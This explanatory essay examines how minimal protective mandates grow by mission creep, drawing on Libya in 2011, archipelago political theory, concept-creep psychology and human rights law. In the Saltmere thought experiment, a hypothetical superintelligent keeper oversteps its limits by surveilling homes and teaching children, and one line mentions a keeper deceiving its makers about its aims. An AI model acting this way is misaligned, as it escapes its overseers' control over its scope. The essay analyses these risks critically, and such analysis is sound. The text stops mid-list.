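# How minimal protections grow into paternalism, and whether a superintelligent protector's mandate could stay small

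## What a minimal protective floor is and the ways it can grow

A minimal protective floor is a short set of protections that every community in a larger order must respect, whatever its own rules. A ban on torture is the usual example. The body that enforces the floor is its keeper. In proposals for the far future, the keeper is often a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A floor is appealing because it lets people who disagree about almost everything live by their own rules while nobody has to endure the worst treatment. But the list of protections may not stay short. The keeper's mandate (what it may do, and for what purpose) can grow by steps that each seem reasonable, until the keeper runs the lives of the people it began by protecting. This is commonly called mission creep.

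### Libya in 2011

On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Qadhafi's forces closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The key paragraph, which the human rights federation FIDH reproduces, let states take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, but ruled out any foreign occupation force. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), a press release on the meeting, records that the resolution's supporters stressed that its only objective was to protect civilians. Russia's ambassador abstained and complained that nobody had told him who would enforce the measures, how, or where the engagement would stop.

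Four weeks later Cameron, Obama and Sarkozy, the leaders of Britain, the United States and France, wrote in *Joint article on Libya* that their mandate was not to remove Qadhafi by force, but that NATO must keep up its operations for as long as he held power. In practice, a campaign that can end only when a ruler goes is more or less a campaign to remove him. His government fell later that year. In 2016 the UK House of Commons' Foreign Affairs Committee found in its *3rd Report* that a limited intervention to protect civilians had quickly drifted into an "opportunist policy of regime change", as quoted by Middle East Eye.

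Lord Richards, the head of Britain's armed forces during the campaign, had already given the committee the best reply to that charge. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), he said people came to realise that they could not protect civilians without confronting the regime, which probably meant changing it. Saving Benghazi did not protect Misrata, which was also under great threat. Richards granted that the mission had changed but called the change "ineluctable", because removing the regime had become the accepted way to keep civilians safe in the long term.

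Richards had built a pause into the British plan, to follow the rescue of Benghazi and give politics another chance. The allies did not accept it, and events moved too fast for it to gain much support in London. He conceded that the fighting might have had to start again if Qadhafi refused to negotiate. Neither critics nor defenders of the larger mandate can show whether the smaller mission would have been enough, because it was never tested, and this difficulty recurs in judging such cases.

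### A world of many communities

Libya involved one regime and one emergency, whereas the proposals at issue here concern a permanent order of many societies. Robert Nozick gave this idea its best-known modern form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ so much that no single society could be best for all of them. He therefore proposed a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities as they please, and a community can be far more restrictive than the framework itself. Nozick recognized that children were a hard case, because someone has to make sure they know of the alternatives. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) quotes Nozick's formula that "utopia will consist of utopias" and suggests that the idea is now arguably the nearest thing to a consensus among writers on AI alignment and effective altruism about what a good future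 with advanced AI would look like.

Chandran Kukathas wanted central authority to do even less. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he pictured the communities of a free society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration. The basic freedom is to associate with others and to leave them, and no authority has the standing to impose a common idea of justice. Kukathas accepted that some communities will treat their members badly, including members who cannot easily leave, because he thought an authority with the power to correct every community was the greater danger.

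Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) is the most useful of the three for the present question, because it gives the central body a definite job. Alexander imagines that a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and hands out ships to any group that wants to found a colony. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, with these duties:

- It bans war between communities, and an army that all of them pay for stops any invader.
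- It deals with externalities, meaning damage that spills over borders, such as carbon emissions that threaten other islands.
- It keeps unwanted media out of any community that wants none. Each community decides how much contact it has with outside ideas.
- It guarantees exit. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy for a free ticket, and a community that tries to hold people back faces overwhelming force.
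- It enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Every child also takes a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to reach them.
- It taxes people who enjoy the schools of a high-tax community and then move away to avoid paying for them.

UniGov also runs a capital that admits everyone. Alexander says UniGov does very little apart from the parts about children and taxes, and he likens it to the libertarian night-watchman state. But those exceptions are large. He starts with only a right to leave, which he calls the absolute minimum. An abused child may not know that escape is possible, or may feel too guilty to try, so UniGov needs laws on upbringing. Children also need to learn what lies beyond the island, which those laws don't ensure, so UniGov needs a class that teaches a basic view of the world free of brainwashing. UniGov's first task was to prevent invasions,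 and it now has to decide what counts as brainwashing.

In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong questions this point, asking who controls the army, who teaches the class and who writes the curriculum. Because UniGov has soldiers, schools, taxes and a capital, the critic concludes that it decides everything and that the islands hardly matter. Commenters replied that Alexander had offered a model for thinking about whether to move towards or away from such a world, and never meant it to hold up at every point. That is a fair defence of the essay, but it does not help anyone who wants to build such a world.

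UniGov's list has no ban on torture. Alexander relies on exit instead, expecting that people will leave a cruel island and that the threat of their leaving will restrain its rulers. Yet he doubts that exit has much effect today. Americans can move freely among fifty states but seldom do so for political reasons, because property, family, friends and jobs keep them where they are. Ramsahoye describes a worse possibility, in which a community uses advanced AI to shape its members' values so that none of them ever wants to leave. The less people can rely on exit, the stronger the case for a floor that bans certain acts within communities.

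A superintelligent keeper could watch every community at once and stop a forbidden act anywhere, which no UniGov army could do. It would also lack the usual limits on human protectors, such as expense and the risk of defeat.

### Harm to others, and a person's own good

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), permits the use of power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Their own good is not a sufficient reason. The principle looks like a ready-made limit for any protector. Mill applied it to members of a "civilised community", which excluded children and whole peoples he considered backward.

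McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, break Mill's harm principle into two claims: that preventing harm to others is a reason for coercion, though other considerations may outweigh it, and that nothing else is a reason. They give up the second claim, since liberals accept taxes for public goods and laws that protect rights even where a violation does no harm. The first claim needs a definition of harm that includes real harms but excludes offence, shock and disapproval. They call the difficulty of finding one the scope problem. If merely outraging people counts as harming them, the principle will permit a ban on almost anything.

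Their own solution defines harm in terms of needs. Roughly, a living thing suffers harm when bodily damage or surrounding conditions impair the capacities by which it meets its needs. Offence alone does not qualify. The definition still gives a keeper considerable discretion, because it covers all organisms and, for human citizens, includes damage to the capacity to judge questions of justice and to form a conception of a good life. A keeper using it could plausibly find harm in a village school that teaches a single creed.

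Alexander illustrates the same difficulty with a strict and a loose version of the harm principle. The strict version lets government act against violence and theft and very little else. The loose version adds indirect harms, such as tobacco advertising or the erosion of trust in a neighbourhood. He observes that hardly anyone will settle for the strict version, and that the loose one brings back the old fights over how other people live, because each side can describe what it dislikes as a harm. How much the principle limits power therefore depends on how narrowly harm is defined.

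Mill meant to exclude paternalism. On Gerald Dworkin's standard definition, one party treats another paternalistically when it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, because it believes the other will be better off. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguished soft paternalism from hard. A soft paternalist intervenes only when a dangerous choice is not really the person's own, because of something such as ignorance, pressure or illness, or for long enough to find out whether it is. In Mill's example, an official may seize a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. A hard paternalist would keep the man off the bridge even if he knew its condition and wanted to cross.

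### Four ways a mandate grows

Suppose three thousand people live on an island called Saltmere under a severe religious rule, and their protective floor is a single prohibition: no community may torture anyone. The island's wardens beat a suspected thief to make him confess. He complains, and the keeper stops the beating. Few people would object. The keeper's mandate can grow from here in four ways.

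The floor can gain more protections. The wardens stop beating suspects and instead lock the next one in a cell for two years without a hearing. On most readings this is not torture, so the keeper has no power to act, and outsiders want a second protection, against arbitrary imprisonment. A forced marriage leads to a third, and the death of a child who had no doctor leads to a fourth. Each addition would win wide support on its own, but after twenty of them Saltmere no longer makes its own laws on crime, marriage or medicine.

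The items can also take on wider meanings while the list stays at one line. Someone argues, with good reason, that long isolation can break a mind as thoroughly as a beating, and "torture" comes to include solitary confinement. Saltmere turns instead to shunning, where neighbours refuse to speak to an offender for a month. Shunning is also a kind of isolation, so "torture" could come to include it too. With a little more stretching, the word could cover the misery of a child who hears about hell every week. Psychologists call this widening of harm-related words "concept creep". It is difficult to notice from the outside because the text of the ban never changes.

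The floor can also grow if the word "anyone" is read to cover more kinds of beings. Saltmere's farmers kill pigs without stunning them, and pigs can suffer, so the word could include them. If the islanders run computer programs that turn out to have experiences, the same reasoning applies to the programs. Unlike the growth described so far, this kind may correct a moral mistake that the first drafters made. For the farmers, the practical effect is much the same either way, since the keeper now has a say in how they make their living.

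Finally, the keeper can turn to stronger means. At first it only answers complaints. A prisoner in a cellar cannot complain, so the keeper puts sensors in the cells, and later in private houses, where most of the remaining cruelty happens. The sensors show that beatings tend to follow drinking, so it closes the tavern before anyone is beaten. To prevent cruelty even earlier, it starts a weekly class to teach Saltmere's children why pain is a bad way to get at the truth. The keeper now watches homes and teaches children, though the ban still has one line, keeps its original meaning and protects only human beings. UniGov's compulsory class is growth of this kind, and so, for the most part, was the intervention in Libya. The people under protection and the harm they faced stayed roughly the same, while the means went from halting an advance to bringing down a government. Resolution 1973 made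 that easy, because the phrase "all necessary measures" sets a purpose without specifying the means.

These kinds of growth reinforce one another. If frightening a child counts as torture, the keeper has to monitor sermons as well as cells. If pigs are protected, it has to monitor barns too. The kinds of growth also need different safeguards. A rule against adding to the list would have kept arbitrary imprisonment off it, but would not have prevented the expansions involving the sermons, the pigs or the tavern.

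Much of this growth is not paternalism. When the keeper rescues the thief, it protects him from other people at his own request, and Mill would have approved. But some adults on Saltmere scourge themselves every spring as a penance and want to go on doing it. A keeper that stops them for their own good meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. It may claim to be only a soft paternalist, checking that the penitents have chosen freely. But they grew up on the island and have heard since infancy that pain cleanses. How far a soft paternalist can interfere depends on what counts as voluntary, much as the reach of Mill's principle depends on what counts as harm. If such an upbringing is enough to make a choice involuntary, the keeper can overrule nearly any choice a devout islander makes, and soft paternalism ends up allowing the same interference as hard paternalism.

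### Honest drift and pretext

A mandate can outgrow its purpose even when everyone acts in good faith. In this honest drift, the people in charge believe at each step that the original purpose requires the next one. A mandate can also grow through pretext, when someone wanted the larger power from the start and used the protective purpose as cover, though the results may look the same to the people affected.

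Libya shows how hard it can be to tell which has happened. Richards told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the first plans did not include regime change, and that he had no doubt the initial aim was to protect the people of Benghazi. In Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016), the committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, also accepted that a desire to protect civilians drove British policy at first. Both accounts support drift. But Richards also recalled that some people began talking about Qadhafi while British forces were still evacuating foreigners, before the defence of Benghazi. An MP on the committee who had visited the city within about a week of the first strikes there said that the officials he met already seemed to be thinking of regime change. According to the United Nations, Germany's ambassador, explaining his abstention on the night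 of the vote, said the Council's intention included a message to Qadhafi to give up power immediately. Most of the planners probably drifted, and some were probably glad of the direction.

One partial test of whether a protector is acting on a pretext is whether it pauses after meeting its first aim. Someone acting on a pretext has reason not to pause, because a pause might show that the job is done. But refusing to pause proves little by itself, since sincere people caught up in a campaign also refuse, as Richards found.

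The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Picking trustworthy protectors and examining their motives helps against pretext but does almost nothing against drift, where the motives are already good. A superintelligent keeper that deceived its makers about its aims would be a case of pretext, and much AI safety work is meant to rule that out. A keeper that sincerely wanted to prevent torture, and reasoned carefully about what prevention required, could still end up closing the tavern on Saltmere.

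## How the meaning of harm widens

In psychology, words for harm have stretched much as "torture" could on Saltmere. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) examined six concepts that had come to cover far more than they once did: abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. He called it horizontal creep when a concept extends to a new kind of case, as when psychologists began to count neglect as abuse. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases, as when "prejudice", which used to mean open bigotry, came to include subtle slights.

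A keeper's mandate can grow in either direction. Horizontal creep would extend a ban on torture from Saltmere's cells to its chapel, where children hear about hell. Vertical creep would still limit the ban to the cells, but the keeper would step in whenever a guard shoved a prisoner.

### Bullying

Dan Olweus, a Norwegian psychologist, gave bullying its first systematic definition in the 1970s, and it was narrow. As an article in The Conversation explains, the behaviour had to be intentional and repeated, and the bully had to be more powerful than the victim. Olweus classed a single shove between equals as aggression rather than bullying.

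Later researchers relaxed all of these conditions. They argued that bullying need not always be deliberate or repeated, and they counted popularity or skill with technology as power. They also began to take the recipient's word on whether there was intent, harm or an imbalance of power, which leaves an outsider with little to check.

The concept of bullying also spread to new kinds of behaviour. Psychologists came to include shunning and rumour-spreading as well as threats and blows, and Saltmere's keeper might make the same move from violence to shunning. The word also came to cover conduct in the office as well as the playground. The Workplace Bullying Institute, an advocacy body, credits the phrase "workplace bullying" to the English activist Andrea Adams, who published a book on the subject in 1992. Books mentioned bullying more than three times as often in 2005 as in 1990.

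Most of these steps have a sensible argument behind them. A cruel message posted once can reach a whole school, so it is hard to see why the sender should have to post it twice before it counts as bullying. But someone who accepted each argument in turn would end up applying the word to one careless remark between colleagues of equal rank, which meets none of Olweus's criteria.

### Trauma

The history of trauma is longer, and official manuals record much of it. *The Creeping Concept of Trauma* (Haslam and McGrath, 2020) begins in 1884 with the German pathologist Georg Eduard von Rindfleisch, who considered trauma an external attack that forcibly altered the body's physical or chemical make-up. Near the end of that century, Sigmund Freud and Pierre Janet extended the idea to injuries of the mind. American psychiatry was slow to follow. The first edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM,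 published in 1952, used "trauma" and related words at least 76 times, almost always about head injuries.

The third edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) introduced post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 1980. Doctors could diagnose it only after an event "outside the range of usual human experience". Rape, combat and natural disasters normally qualified, whereas bereavement, chronic illness and marital conflict did not. The patient also had to have experienced the event in person.

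Later editions of the manual loosened both limits. The 1987 revision accepted events that had happened to friends or relatives, even if the patient only heard about them afterwards. The fourth edition, in 1994, also accepted events that happened to strangers. Over the same period the manual put less weight on how extreme an event was and more on how much distress it caused. Psychiatrists had defined traumatic events by their rarity in 1980, but a 2001 study estimated that 89.6% of Americans had experienced one under the definition in force by then.

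Haslam and McGrath think the revisions were well reasoned because they followed evidence about which events produced the symptoms. The episode is therefore a good example of honest drift. The diagnosis existed to help people with a certain kind of suffering, but a rule about what could cause that suffering excluded some of them. Any protector whose limits keep it from helping some of the people it wants to help will have the same reason to loosen those limits.

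However, an institution with written criteria can also keep its definitions from widening, or narrow them again. The fifth edition of the manual, in 2013, corrected the rule about strangers. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021) describes a meta-analysis of studies that applied successive editions to the same people. The meta-analysis found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although the definitions of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and some eating and substance use disorders did expand.

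Usage outside the manual has been looser. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, a US government agency, applies the word "trauma" to any event or "set of circumstances" that a person experiences as physically or emotionally harmful. In everyday speech, people apply it to graduate school. Haslam and McGrath suspect that the official revisions encouraged this looser usage, since changes in expert definitions become diluted as they spread to the public.

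### When the target becomes rare

Psychiatrists revise their manuals through argument and evidence. A set of laboratory experiments suggests that a concept can also widen without any argument, because clear examples of it have become rare.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue. The students had to say whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots the researchers made blue ones less common for some of the students. By the end those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier rejected as purple. Students who saw a steady mix did not change. The sample was small, with 21 people in the analysis, but four more studies with dots bore out the result:

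- The researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and the concept still expanded.
- They told some people to be consistent and offered others money for it as well. Neither measure removed the effect.
- They cut the number of blue dots suddenly instead of gradually, with the same result.
- They made blue dots more common, and the effect reversed, so that people called fewer dots blue.

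Two further studies used harder judgements. In one, people judged which of 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see a threat in faces they would earlier have considered harmless. In the other, people acted as members of an ethics board and ruled on 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues tested warnings and payment only in the dot studies, so it is unknown whether either would have kept the ethics board's standards from shifting.

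For some concepts this flexibility is useful. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. A protective floor is supposed to work like the law of assault, with a threshold that stays the same even as the world improves.

A successful keeper would be in the same position as those students. Suppose it ends beatings on every island within ten years. Inspectors who began when the cells held men with broken hands would have considered a month's shunning minor. Their successors have never seen a beating, and shunning is the worst thing in their reports. They may sincerely conclude that cruelty is as common as ever and that the keeper's work has barely started. One of the researchers said in Reuell's *The Problem with Solving Problems*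 that awareness of the danger is not enough to prevent this, and no one yet knows what would be.

That is an extrapolation, as Levari and colleagues acknowledge when they write that their results "may have" implications for institutions. They tested individual students, who sat at a screen with no precedents, colleagues or appeals, and no definition of blue to consult. With an instrument that measured colour, the students could easily have kept their standard constant. No instrument measures cruelty, but "striking a prisoner" is much easier to apply consistently than "treating a prisoner badly".

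Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in a large body of research, mostly on visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. A keeper that had not seen torture for a century might therefore fail to recognise it. The dot experiments would benefit from more independent checks, and FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page nominates them for replication and seeks collaborators.

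We also have little reason to assume that an AI would drift as people do. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), the language model LLaMA-3 had to pick out harmful sentences from long prompts in which between 5% and 50% of the sentences were harmful. As that share rose, the model found harmful sentences more easily and became more inclined to call sentences harmful. This is roughly the reverse of the effect with dots. But the test varied the mix within single prompts, so it doesn't show how a system's standards would change over years of enforcement, and LLaMA-3 is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence.

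### People with broad concepts of harm

Some people apply words for harm much more widely than others. McGrath and Haslam, in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, built a questionnaire to measure the difference. Respondents read forty short stories, ten each about possible cases of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma, and rate on a six-point scale how far they agree that each story is an example of the concept in question. McGrath and Haslam selected the stories from a pool of 66 with the help of 350 American online workers. They then gave the scale to a second American sample, analysing 301 people's responses, and to 341 psychology undergraduates, mostly of Asian or Anglo-Australian background.

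Respondents with a broad concept of one kind of harm tended to have broad concepts of the others, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.5. This held even for bullying and mental disorder, which have little in common except that both involve harm. Among the Americans, the best predictors of a broad concept were a morality centred on preventing harm and liberal politics. Students with broader concepts tended to be more sympathetic to others and more prone to anxiety and other negative emotions. Women scored slightly higher than men in both groups. Age made no significant difference in the American sample, which counts against the idea that broad concepts belong to a fragile younger generation. The best set of predictors left most of the variation unexplained, accounting for 34% of it among the Americans and 12% among the students.

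McGrath and Haslam asked the students how much moral concern they had for thirty entities, including close friends, dolphins and coral reefs. The answers had no significant relation to how broadly the students defined harm. If that holds up elsewhere, caring about more kinds of beings and seeing more things as harmful are largely separate traits. A floor could then grow to protect Saltmere's pigs without any change in what counts as torture.

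Other studies link broad concepts of harm to traits besides compassion. The article in The Conversation describes research in which 124 parents judged whether 25 behaviours were bullying. Those who said yes more often were somewhat more likely to feel entitled and to see themselves as victims. McGrath and Haslam, however, found no link between broad concepts and sensitivity to injustice against oneself. Sherwood's (2025) doctoral dissertation found that empathy and left-wing authoritarianism were the main predictors of support for wider concepts, and that the older group was more supportive. When Sherwood tried to raise people's empathy experimentally, the only overall effect was on prejudice. Empathy may therefore accompany broad concepts without doing much to cause them.

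Anyone choosing staff for a protective body would want people who care about the suffering of strangers. On this evidence, such people also tend, to a modest degree, to have broader ideas of what counts as suffering. Those ideas affect how people judge particular cases. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* reports that people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to judge that workplace sexism had harmed a woman, that she deserved compensation and that the man responsible deserved punishment. Selecting protectors for compassion may therefore somewhat widen what the body treats as harm.

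### Evidence from large collections of text

Researchers use questionnaires to compare people at one moment. To track how a word's meaning changes over decades, they use corpora, large collections of dated text, and look at which words appear near it.

The corpus evidence for horizontal creep is fairly good. Haslam and McGrath describe a study by Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam of more than 800,000 abstracts from psychology journals, published between 1970 and 2019. "Addiction" began to appear near "gaming", "internet" and "smartphone", and "bullying" near "workplace". These concepts widened most between the 1980s and the 1990s, and more slowly afterwards.

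Vertical creep is harder to find. Researchers usually look for it by scoring the five words on either side of each use of a term such as "trauma" for unpleasantness and emotional intensity. If people are applying the term to milder events, the neighbouring words should become milder too, as those around "trauma" did in psychology abstracts. In *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) expected the same of "anxiety" and "depression" between 1970 and 2018. Instead, the words around both terms became more severe, both in more than 133 million words of psychology abstracts and in over 500 million words of general American text, possibly because writers increasingly treated anxiety and depression as clinical conditions.

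More recent work has not confirmed the original prediction. Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, analysed the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. "Trauma" and "anxiety" showed no significant change in severity. "Depression" became more severe, but the trend disappeared once they allowed for how often the word came up in discussions of mental health. The names of specific disorders, taken together, did come to appear in milder contexts. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) compared the 1910s with the 2000s and found that abuse, addiction, harassment and trauma ranked relatively high among words that had moved in a negative direction. That suggests the words have become darker, but not that they cover a wider range of things.

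None of this refutes vertical creep, because the method measures tone and infers meaning from it. A student who calls a disappointing exam traumatic may well use other strong words around it, which would raise the score even though the threshold had fallen. Changes in written definitions, such as the DSM's rules on trauma and the criteria for bullying, are better evidence that thresholds have fallen. They are also more relevant to a keeper, because a keeper enforces a definition.

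### Causes, and the case for wider concepts

*A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) lists three explanations that theorists have offered for this widening. The first is that Western culture has become more sensitive to harm. Haslam and McGrath cite a study of books published between 1900 and 2007, in which the language of harm and care declined gradually until about 1980 and then rose sharply. Concepts of harm widened fastest at around the same time, though the timing cannot show which change drove the other. The second is that serious harm has become less common, so people notice lesser harms, as the dot experiments would suggest. The third, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that "opprobrium entrepreneurs" deliberately change definitions to stigmatise behaviour that others tolerate.

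A keeper could do little about the second of these causes, since its job is to make serious harm rare. It would also give Sunstein's entrepreneurs a strong incentive. If the floor prohibits only torture, people can bring the keeper in only by calling something torture. Saltmere's dissenters would have good reason to call a month's shunning torture, and many would believe it.

Wider concepts of harm may be justified. The main reply to worries about concept creep is that wider concepts have exposed suffering that people used to ignore. A neglected child, for example, can be in as much danger as a beaten one. Haslam and McGrath add that people whose distress fitted no diagnosis can now get treatment, and that workers can call a domineering boss a bully and expect others to take it seriously. They say explicitly that they are not claiming "trauma" has stretched too far. Older definitions have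 no special authority just because they came first, so evidence that a concept has widened cannot settle whether it should have. Commentators have nonetheless used the idea of concept creep critically. Haidt (2016), in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus*, connected it with censorship at universities. Haslam told McBain (2022), in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war*, that he had not expected his paper to attract so much attention.

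Widening the concept of harm also has drawbacks, including for the people with the gravest complaints. In five experiments reported in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) gave 1,819 Americans marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. A concept seemed less serious when it was stretched to include marginal cases. Very different communities accept a protector because torture horrifies them all. That agreement, which torture victims depend on, may weaken if half the protector's cases concern shunning.

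Wider meanings of harm are linked to paternalism by how people see victims. McGrath and Haslam draw on the theory of moral typecasting, which holds that people who see someone as a victim also tend to see that person as less capable of acting for themselves. As more experiences count as harm, more people appear to need someone else to decide for them, though they may not see themselves that way. Haslam and McGrath describe interviews with the children of Holocaust survivors in Israel, whom researchers had often studied as possible cases of PTSD. The interviewees denied that their parents' trauma had passed to them, but readily said that it had "scratched" them.

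A keeper with a broad enough concept of trauma would overrule that account. On Saltmere, it could classify everyone who grew up hearing sermons about hell as traumatised, and cite that as evidence that the adults who whip themselves each spring have not chosen freely.

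## Human rights: longer lists and wider readings

Psychologists who widen the meaning of trauma change what their colleagues study and treat, but a human rights court that widens the meaning of degrading treatment may force a government to change its laws. International human rights law is also the closest thing the world has to a shared set of minimal protections, because states with very different religions and political systems have accepted many of the same standards.

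Critics complain that human rights no longer look like a minimum. They call the problem rights inflation because the core rights supposedly lose force as rights grow in number and scope, much as money loses value when a government prints too much. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights “inflation”*, an essay that defends the growth, separates three complaints: that governments and UN bodies proclaim new rights, that courts and committees read old rights more widely than the drafters intended, and that campaigners apply the language of rights to new fields such as business and the environment.

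### New rights

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. It has 30 articles and is not a binding treaty, but many binding treaties followed. In a 2013 *Foreign Affairs* article (excerpted by The Living Library), Jacob Mchangama and Guglielmo Verdirame, co-founders of the research group Freedom Rights Project, counted 64 human rights agreements under the UN and the Council of Europe, the 46-state body behind the European Convention on Human Rights. A state that belonged to both organisations and ratified every agreement would have to comply with 1,377 provisions.

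Mchangama and Verdirame concede that some of these provisions may be technical. The same right can also appear many times. The ban on torture is in at least four texts: the Universal Declaration, the UN's 1966 treaty on civil and political rights, the European Convention and a 1984 convention of its own. Treaties also split one idea into several. The law professor Eric Posner's list of treaty rights has separate entries for maternity leave, child-care facilities and social security, as well as for the prohibition of torture. The figure of 1,377 is a better guide to how much a government's lawyers have to read than to how many things the government may not do. *Too Much Human Rights Work*, a 2013 reply in Washington Monthly, agreed that Mchangama and Verdirame had identified something important but found many of their examples unimpressive.

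The UN's "special procedures" show more clearly who adds rights and why. These are independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints, each with a mandate to examine one country or one subject worldwide, such as torture or the right to food. They publish their findings, but can visit a country only if its government agrees. Freedman and Mchangama (2016), in *Expanding or Diluting Human Rights*, counted 41 mandates in 2006, when the Council replaced an earlier commission, and 14 more by August 2015.

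Until 1995 nearly all the mandates on particular subjects concerned civil and political rights. Between then and 2013 the two bodies added twelve on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education and housing, and five on collective rights, such as "international solidarity", which belong to peoples or states more than to individuals. To see which governments supported which mandates, Freedman and Mchangama sorted governments by the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that classes countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The table gives the average number of states in each class for and against the mandates that went to a vote.

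| Subject of the mandate | For: Free / Partly Free / Not Free | Against: Free / Partly Free / Not Free |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and political rights | 20 / 9 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 16 / 13 / 12 | 7 / 0 / 0 |
| Collective rights | 7 / 14 / 12 | 13 / under 1 / under 1 |

The averages come from few votes, since fifteen of the nineteen civil and political mandates passed without one. Freedom House also bases its ratings on civil and political rights, so governments it rates Not Free were unlikely to welcome experts on those rights. Freedman and Mchangama accept that their method cannot show that a form of government causes a government to vote a certain way, and that many of the newer mandates came from real concern about poverty and hunger.

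The individual cases Freedman and Mchangama describe are more troubling. Cuba introduced six new mandates, all on economic, social or collective rights. In 2007 it welcomed the expert on the right to food, whose mandate it had sponsored, and he wrote a generally favourable report that left out Cuba's abuses of civil and political rights. In 2009 Cuba agreed to a visit from the expert on torture, but it had still not happened when they wrote. Syria ignored the torture expert's requests for a visit in 2005, 2007 and 2010. In late 2010, months before the uprising against Bashar al-Assad, it received the expert on health, who noted "with dismay" how many Syrians smoked but praised the country's health system.

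In Libya, protectors were suspected of using a narrow purpose as cover for a wider one. Here governments seem to have used additional protections to avoid scrutiny under the original ones. Saltmere's wardens could do the same by proposing a right to clean water, then showing the keeper's inspectors the wells and keeping them away from the cells.

Governments can also use an existing protection to restrict the freedom it was meant to protect. When the mandate on freedom of expression came up for renewal in 2008, Islamic, African and Arab states secured an amendment requiring the expert who held the mandate to report on abuses of free speech that amounted to racial or religious discrimination. Canada objected that an expert appointed to promote free expression would now be policing it. Canada and fourteen other states abstained, and the renewal passed. At the next renewal, in 2011, the amendment's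 opponents did not reopen the argument.

### Wider readings of an old text

The European Convention dates from 1950, and much of its growth has come without any change to its wording. Its court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, can issue binding judgments against governments.

In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man sentenced Anthony Tyrer, a fifteen-year-old who had assaulted another pupil, to three strokes of the birch. The island makes its own criminal law, and its government argued that most residents wanted to keep birching. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978) the Strasbourg judges held that the punishment was degrading, though not torture, and therefore broke Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. They called the Convention a "living instrument", which judges must read in the light of present-day conditions,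 and said the penal standards other European states had come to share were bound to influence them.

This approach makes a community's obligations depend partly on what its neighbours do. As other states gave up corporal punishment, birching on the Isle of Man became harder to defend, even though the text had not changed. In a world of many islands, the same approach would raise the minimum standard whenever most of them reformed, and the most unusual islands would have to change the most.

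The meaning of torture has widened too. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom*, also from 1978, the Court held that hooding suspects, making them stand against a wall for hours and depriving them of sleep and food was inhuman and degrading, but not torture. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), it ruled that police beatings and humiliation had amounted to torture. It added that acts it had once put in the lesser category might count as torture in future, because standards of protection were rising. This is the vertical kind of concept creep, and the judges announced it. Because Article 3 bans the lesser category as well, the change mainly affected how severely the Court condemned a state. If Article 3 had banned only torture, the change would have decided whether the Court could condemn the state at all.

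Article 8 has grown further. It guarantees respect for private and family life, home and correspondence, and an obvious use is to stop the police from opening people's letters. In *Moustaquim v. Belgium* (1991), the Court held that deporting a young Moroccan with a long criminal record violated Article 8, because he had lived in Belgium since infancy and his family was there. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), it applied Article 8 to fumes from a waste plant beside a family's home. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, sixteen of seventeen judges held that Article 8 entitles people to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change, and found Switzerland's climate policy inadequate. The dissenting judge, Tim Eicke, thought the majority had created a new right.

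There is an argument for each step. Fumes can force a family out of its home, just as the police can, and heatwaves kill older people. But an article about respect for private life now gives judges a say in national climate policy. This looks like honest drift, as did the revisions to the definition of PTSD.

The Court also has brakes. Council of Europe's *The Doctrines and Methodology of Interpretation of The European Convention* describes three considerations that shape how it handles individual complaints:

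- Subsidiarity means that national authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights, and the Court steps in only when they fail.
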